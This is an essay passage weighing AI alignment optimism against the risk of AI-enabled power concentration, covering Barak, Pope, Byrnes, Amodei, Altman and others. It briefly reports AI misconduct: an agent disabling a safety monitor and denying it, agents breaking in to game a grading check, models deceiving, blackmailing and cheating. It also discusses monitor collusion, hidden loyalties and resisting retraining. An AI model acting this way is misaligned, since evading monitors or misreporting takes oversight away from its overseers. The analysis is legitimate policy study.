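This last objection is a good one against AI that leaks or sabotages, but a weaker one against AI that only declines. If a model won't draft an order to arrest the opposition, the president can still look for a human who will, as presidents have always had to. The objection about demand is harder to answer because, however good the public model's character is, its refusals are irrelevant if the army can buy a version that doesn't refuse.

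Barak instead wants AI to monitor officials on behalf of those who are supposed to hold them to account. An AI monitor could be allowed to read far more classified material than any human inspector, because its memory can be wiped afterwards. Officials could not hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. He also wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI, since legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

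Such monitors have to be trustworthy themselves. Barak thinks they can be, because today's models fail in ways related to the task they were given and do not secretly work together towards some other goal. He grants that this could change as models improve. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had already removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The political difficulty is at least as serious. A monitor can't inspect a system if the president denies it access, and its report is useful only if someone is willing and able to act on it.

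### The case for moral AI, and an order that looks lawful

Some people argue that moral AI is safer than obedient AI, at least when it comes to concentrated power. If both are about equally hard to build, the main difference is who ends up in charge. Obedient AI would give control of the future to whichever governments, companies and rich individuals command it, and power tends to corrupt them. Moral AI would still hold its owners to decent standards even after they stopped caring about those standards. Forethought cites the 1991 Soviet coup attempt as a precedent. The plotters ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the commanders refused and the coup collapsed.

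One reply is that requiring AI to be moral is very demanding, because it would need good judgment about ethical questions that people have never settled, and a mistake could be very hard to undo. People with obedient AI might misuse it, but humanity has at least some record of improving its moral views.

Suppose an AI system runs an army's logistics on a classified network. It receives a correctly signed order that cites an emergency law. It is told to deploy armed robots to secure the parliament and the national broadcaster against a terrorist attack, and to cut off the phones of forty named suspects. The order could be a response to a real threat or the start of a coup.

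An obedient AI would carry out an order that helps someone seize power. An AI loyal to the law would too, if the order were properly signed and authorized by statute. Having the AI consider how an honest judge would rule doesn't help much when its only facts come from the person who gave the order.

A moral AI has to guess whether such an order belongs to a coup. If one in a thousand does, an AI that refuses 90% of the coup orders and 5% of the genuine ones would refuse about 55 genuine orders for every coup order it caught. The army would replace it long before the coup came, probably with a model that refuses nothing. The Soviet commanders had an easier decision, since they knew whom they were being asked to attack.

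Barak's monitor does better because it can flag the order to a parliamentary committee without blocking it, so a false alarm takes only a little of the committee's time. If the forty suspects are opposition politicians, the committee will recognise their names, but the robots may already be inside the building by then.

A narrower kind of refusal could delay a coup. The AI could follow a fixed rule never to send armed force into parliament without approval from a second official whom the president can't dismiss. It could apply this rule without working out whether a coup was under way, and generals would know in advance what it would do. Forethought recommends something similar, called "compromise alignment", in which the main holders of power agree in advance on how AI should behave, ideally with a way for each of them to check that it does. This answers Barak's point about missing context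 and much of his point about predictability. The protection then comes from a political agreement reached before the crisis, which the AI follows.

### Choosing the values and keeping them

Aligned AI will refuse to help seize power only if the people who control its training choose values or rules that constrain themselves. Forethought gives some reasons to hope they will. Constitutional crises are rare, so a company loses little business by training its AI to behave well in one. Public expectations are still forming, and people who get used to AI with ethical commitments may be horrified by AI without them. Governments will certainly demand AI that won't help to overthrow them. But that gives a government no reason to want AI that would refuse to keep it in power illegally.

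The values that would make an AI refuse also have to last. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. That is sensible, but it leaves Anthropic free to remove the instruction that Claude refuse to help Anthropic seize power. The company could also train a different model without that instruction.

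A model could protect its values by resisting retraining, but people who fear an AI takeover want to prevent that resistance. OpenAI requires its models to accept correction, which makes a takeover less likely but also lets whoever controls OpenAI change what the models will refuse. An optimist who wants protection against both an AI takeover and people using AI to seize power needs a safeguard outside the model, such as a law requiring several independent parties to approve changes to the values of military AI.

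The optimist in the earlier example put the risk of takeover at 1% and the risk of concentrated power at 9.8%, assuming that aligned AI obeys its controllers. If there is a 50% chance that developers will instead choose AI that refuses to help seize power, that they will keep it that way, and that its refusals will work, the risk of concentrated power falls to 4.9%. To bring it below 1%, she needs to put that chance at about 90%. That estimate has to cover every system a plotter could use, including the equivalents of the models that complied with at least half of Hall's direct requests.

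## Alignment optimists who accept the conclusion

Other optimists think AI will do what its controllers want rather than refuse, so they worry about the controllers. In a 2023 essay for an online debate about pausing AI development, the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope argued that AI will probably be much easier to control than people are, and that by default this will give more control to organisations that are already large and rich.

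### From easy control to centralised power

Pope gives three reasons why AI is easier to control than people, the first being that developers have more ways to influence an AI than people have to influence one another. People control one another mostly by changing what the other person sees and hears, through threats, bribes, arguments and emotional appeals. Developers decide everything an AI system sees. They can try one prompt after another without the system detecting it, and they suffer no consequences for lying to it. Parents and schools control only a small part of a child's learning experience, whereas developers choose all of an AI's training data and the reward for each of its actions. Developers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, for which the nearest human equivalent, Pope suggests, is getting somebody drunk.

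His second reason is that AI systems have no rights. Employers aren't allowed to put electrodes in employees' brains to make them more devoted to their jobs, but AI researchers routinely do the equivalent to models. GPT-4, the leading model when Pope was writing, spent nearly all its time working for OpenAI without pay.

The third is that research on controlling AI is easier than research on controlling people. After each experiment, a researcher can restore the AI to its exact earlier state and try something else. A method that works on one copy works on all the others. Spending $50 million to control one person perfectly would be a poor investment, but spending it to control an AI system that a company can copy at will would be a bargain. Pope therefore expected the ability to control AI to improve much faster than the ability to control people.

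None of this determines who will control AI, and Pope uses economics to answer that question. Developers make AI more capable by building bigger models, training them for longer, or giving them more computing power when they run, all of which cost money. Being rich is therefore one of the best strategies for building very powerful AI, and he expected a handful of large organisations to stay in the lead.

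In Pope's view, societies have so far relied on a kind of "universal basic intelligence". A billionaire can hire clever people, but he isn't a thousand times cleverer than an ordinary person, and the people he hires think for themselves. Once governments, companies and rich individuals can "directly convert money into extremely loyal intelligence", societies could become more centralised than any in history, and Pope thinks that beyond some point they probably wouldn't recover.

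He also thought that this might not take very advanced AI. GPT-4 could already detect forbidden opinions in written messages, so a government that wanted to read everybody's messages would mainly need a way to collect them. If he was right, repression, like a coup, may need less capable AI than a takeover would. But this kind of surveillance mostly helps people who already rule, and would be much less useful to a chief executive who wanted to replace them.

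Pope concedes that one economic force works against centralisation. Running a model costs far less than training it, so once a model has learned a skill, its developer can offer that skill to millions of people cheaply. A powerful person's staff of experts then gives them less of an advantage. He calls this an extremely good point and expects it to slow centralisation significantly. But the owner still has to choose to offer the model to everyone. The concession is also in tension with his own remark that models improve when they get more computing power to run on, because rich users will still get better answers if the best ones cost the most to produce.

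He distinguished regulation from centralisation. He argued that a pause that affected every leading AI company equally would let others catch up, while one that affected only half of them would help the other half pull ahead. He suggested that regulation might reduce centralisation on average, because countries that are behind would probably regulate less. He did fear a government panel with broad discretion over who may use AI for what, because political groups would compete to control it.

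Pope therefore accepts that AI will obey and that few people will control the best systems. He describes how those people could use them to gain lasting power and says that extreme centralisation would be hard to reverse, but he gives no probability that they will do so. An organisation can gain a great deal of influence without ending up in charge of a country, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether that influence would lead to control.

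### What a 1% risk leaves out

Later in 2023 Pope wrote "AI is easy to control" with Nora Belrose, who had argued against a pause in the same debate. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "not the dominant source of risk in the world".

The optimists' main argument is that engineers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do to a brain. If an AI in training were secretly planning to kill its developers, the planning would take up circuits that could be improving its performance, so training would repurpose them. Each generation of controllable AI could also help people control the next.

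Pope's two essays together make most of the argument that if alignment is easy, we should worry about concentrated power. It would be odd to put the chance of AI takeover at only 1%, expect power to centralise by default, and still think takeover is the more likely danger.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) disputes the 1% estimate. He grants for the sake of argument that alignment has an easy technical solution, but still expects a takeover because people may not use it. Someone who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may decide that the best way is to build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others may think it wrong to build only AIs that serve people, trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or simply want to see what happens. If such an AI is capable enough and puts its goal above obedience, it will try to escape human control,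 because people could otherwise stop it. Byrnes therefore expects well-supervised AI to exist alongside AI that ruthlessly seeks power. The outcome then depends on regulation, whether attack is easier than defence, and much else. He leans towards pessimism and doesn't think careful reasoning about these factors could lead to a 1% estimate.

This objection affects the arithmetic because a, the chance of alignment, depends on whether people use the solution as well as whether engineers find it. Someone could be 98% sure that engineers will find a solution but only 80% sure that everyone who needs to use it will.

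Belrose replied that the 1% excludes "misuse-flavored failure modes", so she had considered this part of Byrnes's argument out of scope. She added that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for millennia, which she considered strong evidence that good AI could do the same to rogue AI. She thought the evidence on whether attack or defence has the advantage was mixed, but weakly expected it to be defence, "mainly through centralization-of-power effects".

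The exclusion makes the 1% estimate much less reassuring than it looks. The estimate doesn't cover what people will do with AI that obeys them, so it can't support the claim that AI is safe overall. It may not even cover every AI takeover. A company that carelessly builds an AI with its own goals hasn't misused it in the ordinary sense, but the AI may still take over.

Her remark about centralisation is more revealing, because if concentrated power keeps rogue AI in check, a low risk of takeover comes with a higher risk from whoever holds the power. An optimist who relies on this reason can't also say that power will stay widely spread. She made the remark in half a sentence of a forum discussion and hedged it, so it is hardly a considered theory. Another participant asked whether the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans, in which the people in control did the harm,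 counted against her historical evidence.

The same difficulty arises with jailbreaks. Pope and Belrose deny that jailbreaks show AI to be uncontrollable, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling AI. Pope compares the contest between developers and users to a game of ping-pong, in which the ball changes direction because the players hit it, not because it has an inherent tendency to do so. The researcher Sam Marks objected in a comment on Byrnes's post that a developer who wants a model never to say racist things has failed at alignment if users can easily make it say them.

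Both points seem right. The model is still under human control, but it hasn't kept the values its developer tried to give it. A model that obeys whoever handled it last is reassuring to someone who fears an AI takeover, but not to someone who fears a coup, because anyone who got hold of it could use it to help seize power.

One optimistic commenter in the wider discussion put the risk of extinction below 5%, but the total risk at around 20% after adding outcomes such as stable totalitarianism and extreme suffering. Most of the uncertainty came from governance and misuse. When asked what could stop the first company with obedient AGI from keeping its power, the commenter admitted to feeling somewhat out of their depth.

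### An engineering problem and a political one

People drew a similar inference well before chatbots. Tobias Baumann (2018) argued in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* that advanced AI will probably behave broadly as its operators intend. He allowed for faults like those in ordinary software, which are seldom catastrophic. Based on his own reasoning, he put the chance at about 90%, but he lowered it to about 80% because other thoughtful people were less confident.

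Baumann thought alignment was likely to be solved, though he did not claim it was easy. He expected AI to develop gradually across many systems, so that engineers could fix problems as they appeared. He also expected companies to spend heavily on alignment once they needed it, since a powerful system that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants is not much use. Finally, he thought an AI good enough at learning to be dangerous should also be good at learning what people approve of. It would learn, for instance, that they don't like being manipulated.

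The commercial argument overlooks that an owner can profit from an AI that doesn't share his aims, as long as rewards keep it working, just as an employer can profit from staff who care only about their wages. The market might therefore produce AI that is obedient in the short run but unreliable once it is powerful.

Baumann's most useful point is that alignment is "just an engineering challenge", because nobody is trying to prevent engineers from solving it. He was less sure that people would solve malicious use, which involves an opponent who adapts to whatever the defenders do. This is a good reason to be confident about alignment but not about politics, where a president who wants to stay in office may well look for weaknesses in the constitution. The distinction is less clear when somebody gives an AI a hidden loyalty, since the engineers who test it then have an opponent too.

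But Baumann's main concern was s-risks, the risks of futures with suffering on an enormous scale, rather than concentrated power. He reasoned that if AI will do what people want, it matters more that people want the right things, so he saw a case for persuading them to care about suffering. He also mentioned improving AI policy, avoiding arms races and preventing malicious use. He expected advanced AI to be spread among many systems, and worried that together they might produce a world none of their operators had intended, which is almost the opposite of a world in which a few people get what they want.

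Baumann's allowance for other people's opinions is enough to change which risk is larger under the illustrative figures from the earlier example, which are not his. With those figures, concentrated power is the larger risk at his 90% estimate for alignment, but takeover is larger at his 80% estimate.

### Barak's "bounded misalignment"

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI and Harvard computer scientist who wants AI to monitor officials, had far more capable models to judge by. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, from July 2026, he describes their misalignment as "bounded". He says models still deceive, disobey and cheat, but their failures stay close to the task. A model might follow an instruction literally and miss its point, or pursue the task so single-mindedly that it breaks rules any user would have taken for granted. It usually doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working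 towards something unrelated.

Barak sees no sign of scheming even in models that can clearly carry out long plans. An OpenAI model had recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Some people reply that such models may be hiding their scheming too well. Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training, to catch one that starts to scheme before it gets good at it.

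The idea matters because it would let developers use AI to monitor AI. If each monitor catches 70% of violations and the monitors fail independently, three together would miss only 2.7%. Adding monitors would not help if they colluded with the model they were watching, but Barak thinks that bounded misalignment rules this out. Developers could then use monitors at least as strong as the model they watch.

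Barak applies the same optimism to AI that helps build its successors. He imagines misalignment changing continuously as AI improves and thinks it very unlikely to stay exactly constant, so he expects it to either grow or shrink. Small differences would compound. After twenty generations, about 12% of the original misalignment would remain if each generation passed on 90% to the next, but misalignment would be nearly seven times as great if each passed on 110%. Barak believes that developers can make it shrink, and that this will take investment and good execution more than new discoveries. He gives little evidence for this and says that it "remains to be seen". His view that bounded misalignment is the main kind in current models is an impression, though he is well placed to form one. He doesn't define the term precisely or try to prove the claim.

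In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is "quite positive" about the alignment of current models but very worried about future ones. He would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour that tests can easily detect, but he thinks the problem may well be harder than that. His impression of current models is similar to Barak's, but they disagree about how much can be inferred from those models about later ones.

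*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more hopeful on this point. Its title is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its argument relies on the premise that what AI learns in training will carry over to very different situations. Part of the evidence is that models trained to follow instructions on narrow tasks, such as answering questions in English, also follow them elsewhere. The author also gave Claude difficult ethical dilemmas and found its answers remarkably like those of a trustworthy person. These observations support different conclusions about power, because a president can rely on his AI during a coup if obedience carries over, but perhaps not if respect for the law does.

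The break-in by OpenAI's agents, in the same month as Barak's essay, was an early test of his idea. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises METR's finding that the agents were looking for information about a grading check that OpenAI never ran. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, calls the episode a "textbook-perfect example" of AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. It traces the problem to developers now training models on coding, hacking and games as well as on predicting text. Byrnes had worried in 2023 that people would add this sort of training to language models without asking whether earlier reassurances still applied. Belrose had denied that her arguments depended on AI resembling the language models of the time.

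So far this fits Barak's description, since the agents were pursuing higher scores and not some unrelated goal. But it also shows that a model doesn't need an unrelated goal to attack another company, and Barak himself had warned that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful when the stakes are high. The agents also coordinated on a large scale through a shared message board. It therefore seems less safe to assume that monitors won't collude, although this doesn't prove that a monitor with different instructions would have joined in, since these agents were all under evaluation.

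OpenAI says that monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitors weren't running during the evaluations. Barak believes the missing ingredient is execution, and on that view this was a failure of execution at the company where he works. In early October 2026, Barak's blog (2026) was publishing notes from his Harvard course on AI safety, including a lecture on how models exploit the way they are graded. His students wrote the notes, so they don't reliably show whether the breach changed his mind.

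### Fear of the few and fear of the many

Barak says he is particularly concerned about concentrated power. He wouldn't call a future good if AI or a small unelected group controlled it, even if everyone else lived comfortably. He doubts that inequality alone would lead to such a future, because American voters in both parties dislike AI and a democratic government would have to respond if AI impoverished them. He fears that the country will stop being democratic. Existing laws weren't written for AI that can identify anonymous people or make high-stakes decisions about millions of citizens, and those with the most computing power may use it to gain political power. He has written elsewhere of a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials who would never leak or resign if a government sent them after its opponents.

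In *All Watched Over*, also posted that July, Barak goes further, saying that concentrated power "could be the 'default path'", whether it ends up with a few organisations or with AI itself. His reasoning is close to Pope's. In the 1970s, hobbyists who hoped that computers would liberate people could look forward to smaller and cheaper machines. AI has been moving in the other direction, because developers get more intelligence by using more computing power, data and electricity. The few who can afford this may capture all the wealth it creates. But Barak argues that, despite this trend, voters, institutions and legislators can still decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for freedom.

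But Barak doesn't rank concentrated power as the most likely disaster. If the arrival of AGI goes badly, he expects a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and a terrorist attack panics the government, which then restricts the best models to AI companies and the security services. China begins a secret programme of its own, and one side eventually strikes first. Concentrated power is only one step on the way to war. He also thinks things will more likely than not go well. So he shares the worry about concentrated power but doesn't accept the argument's claim that it is the largest danger left.

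The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen says in *ASI existential risk* that people who find a rogue superintelligence implausible often mistakenly dismiss the risk of catastrophe altogether. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create.

An optimist who concludes that people are now the main danger still has to decide which people to worry about, and dictators are only one possibility. If she fears a president with an obedient army, she will want many others to have strong AI too. If she fears that any of several million users might build a biological weapon, she will want to restrict access, which leaves the strongest AI with governments and a few companies. Barak calls this a tension between control and distribution, and wants any restrictions to be narrow and aimed at measurable risks.

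Barak would keep releasing the best models to the public, with close monitoring. A North Korean intelligence officer might try to misuse a model that could only refuse him, but he would be less likely to try if it might also expose his plan. Barak adds that national security and the training of new AI are the riskiest uses. If a model is reliable enough for those, he thinks, its developers should be able to make it safe enough for everyone else.

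That argument depends on his optimism about alignment. If developers can reduce misalignment, wide access is a reasonable way to keep a few people from dominating the rest. If misalignment grows instead, wide access would put badly misaligned AI in the hands of a billion people, and the case for tightly restricting access would be much stronger.

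## What AI companies and their leaders say about their own power

Boaz Barak's employer, OpenAI, is one of a handful of companies that may control the most capable AI. If a few people take power using obedient AI, the heads of these companies will be well placed to join them or supply the AI. Some of these chief executives come surprisingly close to saying that they themselves are dangerous.

### Leaders who fear both dangers

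In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He worries, among other things, that this country might have hostile aims of its own, and that a dictator or a company might use it to dominate everyone else.

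Amodei thinks misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability", though neither inevitable nor probable from first principles. He disagrees with people who think AI will do nothing dangerous unprompted because developers train it to follow instructions, and says models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated. He also disagrees with people who think training will inevitably make AI seek power. He says they assume an AI with a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb many humanlike personalities from their training text.

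He also ranks the groups that might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for him. They train the best models and know most about using them, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whose opinions they could try to control. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to build would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

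The head of an AI company has an obvious motive for ranking companies last among the threats. Tom Davidson, who doesn't run one, also thinks a company would find a coup harder than a head of state would. But if a company can sell its AI to the army, it could get around its lack of infrastructure by making that AI secretly loyal to the company.

Amodei gives no probabilities and doesn't say whether takeover or tyranny is more likely, but he says the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act carefully. His position is consistent with the argument from easy alignment, although he is less confident about alignment than the optimist in the worked example. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how power had concentrated in companies like his, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

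Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also worries about both dangers. In *Our principles* (2026), he writes that a few companies could control superintelligence, or power could be spread among people. He much prefers the second outcome, and wants democratic processes, not just AI companies, to settle the main decisions about AI. In September he named loss of control and concentrated power as the two scenarios that could derail AI progress (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

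Altman thinks the fear of losing control of AI can lead to concentrated power. In an interview described by Wheatley (2026) in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...*, he said that some people are so nervous about AI escaping control that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a dig at Amodei. Altman's claim is plausible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which might face new rules.

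In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A cap like this would lower P(C), the chance that AI becomes capable enough to decide who rules, and so would reduce both risks in the earlier arithmetic. But someone would have to enforce the cap on every developer, including those that work for governments, and if the enforcer were exempt, it would have the only uncapped AI.

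### Leaders who point elsewhere

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentions centralisation mainly as something his competitors want. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement from July 2025, he writes that superintelligence is "now in sight" and that others in the industry want to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, with humanity living "on a dole of its output". He says Meta would instead give everyone their own superintelligence. He devotes two sentences to safety, saying there will be "novel safety concerns" and Meta must be rigorous about them. He treats Meta's size purely as an advantage, because the company can pay for the infrastructure and already reaches billions of people.

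Zuckerberg comes closer to playing down both dangers than Amodei or Altman does, though he doesn't deny either. He seems to assume that AI will help its users achieve their goals, so he accepts something like operator alignment. He answers the premise that few people will control AI by saying that everybody will have it.

But having access to AI is different from controlling it. Zuckerberg wants an assistant that knows its user deeply and runs on glasses that see what she sees and hear what she hears. If Meta trains and runs that assistant, it can change how the assistant behaves for all users at once. This is close to one of Amodei's fears, that a personal AI agent could get to know someone over years and use what it learns to shape all her opinions. Users would have more control if they could run their own copies. But Zuckerberg also says that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources.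 Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, saw this as a sign that the company might release less than before.

The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, makes a similar criticism of Altman's principles. Altman offers everyone access to AI but says nothing about many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre and still present itself as decentralising power. OpenAI partly answered this in its November statement by saying that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

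Altman described three ways of governing superintelligence to OpenAI's staff in October 2026, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site relaying a report by The Information. He favoured an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. He also mentioned a "Demis" plan, named after Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to merge the leading AI companies. He rejected outright an "Eliezer" plan, in which one company gets so far ahead that it can stop all the others. A competitor's nickname for a plan, reported third-hand, is poor evidence of what Hassabis wants. A merger would put the best AI under one management, so its safety would depend heavily on who supervised that management.

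Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, responded favourably when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Supporting a slowdown for everyone doesn't show how Musk regards his own power. In January, Amodei had used Musk as an example of that power. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of American output, or about $600 billion today, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes in the trillions, and fears that a few rich people could then effectively control government policy.

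### The case for good hands

Amodei fears concentrated power but keeps building AI because, he argues, somebody will build it and the outcome depends on who does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks even a three-year lead could be decisive, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore wants democracies to deny China advanced chips, share them among themselves and use AI to strengthen their own defence.

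Amodei makes a related argument for Anthropic, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A careful company can publish its safety methods for others to copy. It can also attract good recruits with responsible practices, and Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This works better if Anthropic is in the lead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Altman makes a more modest argument, reported by Huxiu, that OpenAI cannot give up its competitive position while it waits for everyone to agree on limits.

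These arguments can show that one leader is better than another without showing that any leader is safe. Suppose k, the chance that capable and obedient AI leads to lasting rule by a few, is 30% if an authoritarian state leads and 5% if democracies do. That is a strong reason to want democracies to lead. But even when k is 5%, concentrated power is a larger risk than misalignment for an optimist who is 98% sure of alignment.

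Even the 5% figure depends on whoever holds the AI staying accountable, meaning that voters, courts or colleagues can still restrain or remove them. AI might remove that accountability, as Amodei acknowledges. He writes that democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but that a government could get around them with AI tools because so few people are needed to operate them. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

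He therefore proposes several restraints on democratic governments, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and rules that give courts and legislatures oversight of such weapons, perhaps by giving judges an "off switch". People facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Members of his proposed coalition of democracies would have to adopt similar safeguards. The plan is weak on timing, because Anthropic already provides AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, while these restraints still depend on legislators.

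Suppose the plan works, and a scrupulous American president takes charge of the world's best AI and an army of drones. Four years later she loses an election to an unscrupulous opponent, who inherits the drones, the data centres and the lead over China. If only her good character kept the drones away from protesters, that protection ends when she leaves office. Some of it survives if the drones obey a court that the new president can't pack or ignore.

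Amodei's reason for urgency makes this problem worse. He fears a runaway advantage, in which the leading AI builds its own successor and nobody else can catch up. If AI progress works this way, it is very important that China doesn't gain that advantage first, and just as important that an American president or chief executive who gains it can still be removed, because no competitor will be strong enough to remove them.

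The same test applies to companies, and OpenAI's documents show how much a company's commitments can change. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and says the company's primary duty is to humanity. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. This at least allowed for the possibility that someone else might be the best one to build AGI.

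Altman's 2026 principles don't repeat the OpenAI charter's promise to help a qualifying competitor. They say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) compares the two documents and notes that in the newer one, OpenAI asks society to contend with each new level of AI capability. Altman also writes that the company may change its principles and will be open about when and why. His October remarks about not losing ground fit badly with the spirit of the charter but don't clearly violate it, since the charter lets OpenAI judge whether a competitor qualifies for its help.

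Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of non-profit filings, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal, and the company still mentions safety elsewhere. Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI. These changes don't prove that OpenAI's intentions got worse, but anyone who trusted the company because of its founding promises would have had to keep checking whether those promises still held. Anthropic's ownership will also change if it goes ahead with its plan to sell shares to the public.

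Barak attacks the good-hands argument in *All Watched Over*. He thinks fear of AI can lead people to believe that "the good guys must win" and that any means are justified. He says the United States has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints. He compares hoping to reach a decentralised future by centralised means to revolutions that end in authoritarian rule.

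Barak wrote this after a discussion with Altman, and his essay criticises a vision of the future that Amodei had sketched, so Barak's employer stood to benefit. That doesn't weaken his point about presidents, but the point leaves open what democracies should do about an authoritarian rival that builds AI anyway. Several companies in several democracies could stay ahead of China without any one of them being in charge, which would satisfy much of what both Barak and Amodei want. Amodei wrote in June that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

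### What the companies have done

Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. He asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and suggests taking Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. A slowdown might well suit the company in the lead, which is a reason to look at what Anthropic has given up. A company that only wanted to look responsible would choose gestures that required little sacrifice.

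Anthropic has accepted delays and political conflict to reduce misalignment and to limit what a government can do with its AI. In November 2026 it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, Landymore reports. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Earlier in the year it had quarrelled publicly with the American defence secretary over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

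Limits on the company's own leaders are less developed. In his January essay, Amodei said only that there may be value in companies publicly promising not to stockpile military hardware, not to use their products for propaganda, and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power "in unaccountable ways". The last promise addresses the danger of exclusive access. In his June essay, he pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and said the industry should explore mechanisms that go further. However, a trust can't restrain an executive if it doesn't know what he is asking the AI to do.

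In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. By November, the company had begun working with such evaluators. Their job is to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training processes and its finished models.

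Of these measures, embedded evaluators come closest to an audit for hidden loyalties, because they have access to training, where someone would plant one. But Amodei describes their work in terms of safety and alignment, and evaluators looking for AI that disobeys Anthropic may not test whether it is too obedient to one person there. A specific ban on hidden loyalties and a log of what senior staff ask unreleased models to do would give evaluators something to check. Anthropic could also withdraw its invitation to them, which is a good argument for Amodei's proposal that governments require every leading company to give evaluators this access.

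Anthropic has supported binding rules, including laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. In June it proposed mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse. Under the proposal, the government could block a model only on those grounds. A model that passed all four tests could still be very useful to an executive planning to seize power.

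It is reasonable to leave that danger out, because a government that could block any AI it considered a threat to the balance of power could use this as a pretext to block its opponents' AI, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. But this is an objection to a government veto, and it wouldn't rule out requiring companies to tell a body that the president doesn't control how their own leaders use AI.

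OpenAI's position on regulation has changed. In August, according to Wheatley, Altman disagreed with Amodei's calls for more government regulation on the grounds that they would sacrifice liberty for safety. In September he welcomed a federal safety framework, and Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he also backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Huxiu, but disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Either arrangement could identify a dangerous product before release, but testers would also need to see how a company's chief executive uses its unreleased models to tell whether he is dangerous.

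## The claim that AI safety regulation is the real path to concentrated power

Sam Altman's complaint is that people who are frightened of AI would trade away too much liberty. Others go much further and argue that rules meant to prevent an AI takeover are the likeliest way for a few people to end up in control of everyone else. The argument has four steps:

1. People exaggerate the danger from misaligned AI.
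2. Governments and companies use that danger to justify licences for developers, pauses in development, or limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
3. Those restrictions leave the best AI to a few companies or to the state.
4. This is worse than the danger that prompted the restrictions.

The argument needs step 1 because step 4 is a comparison, and optimists and pessimists will reach very different answers. Still, a licensing system that led to tyranny might be a bad idea even if misalignment were a serious danger.

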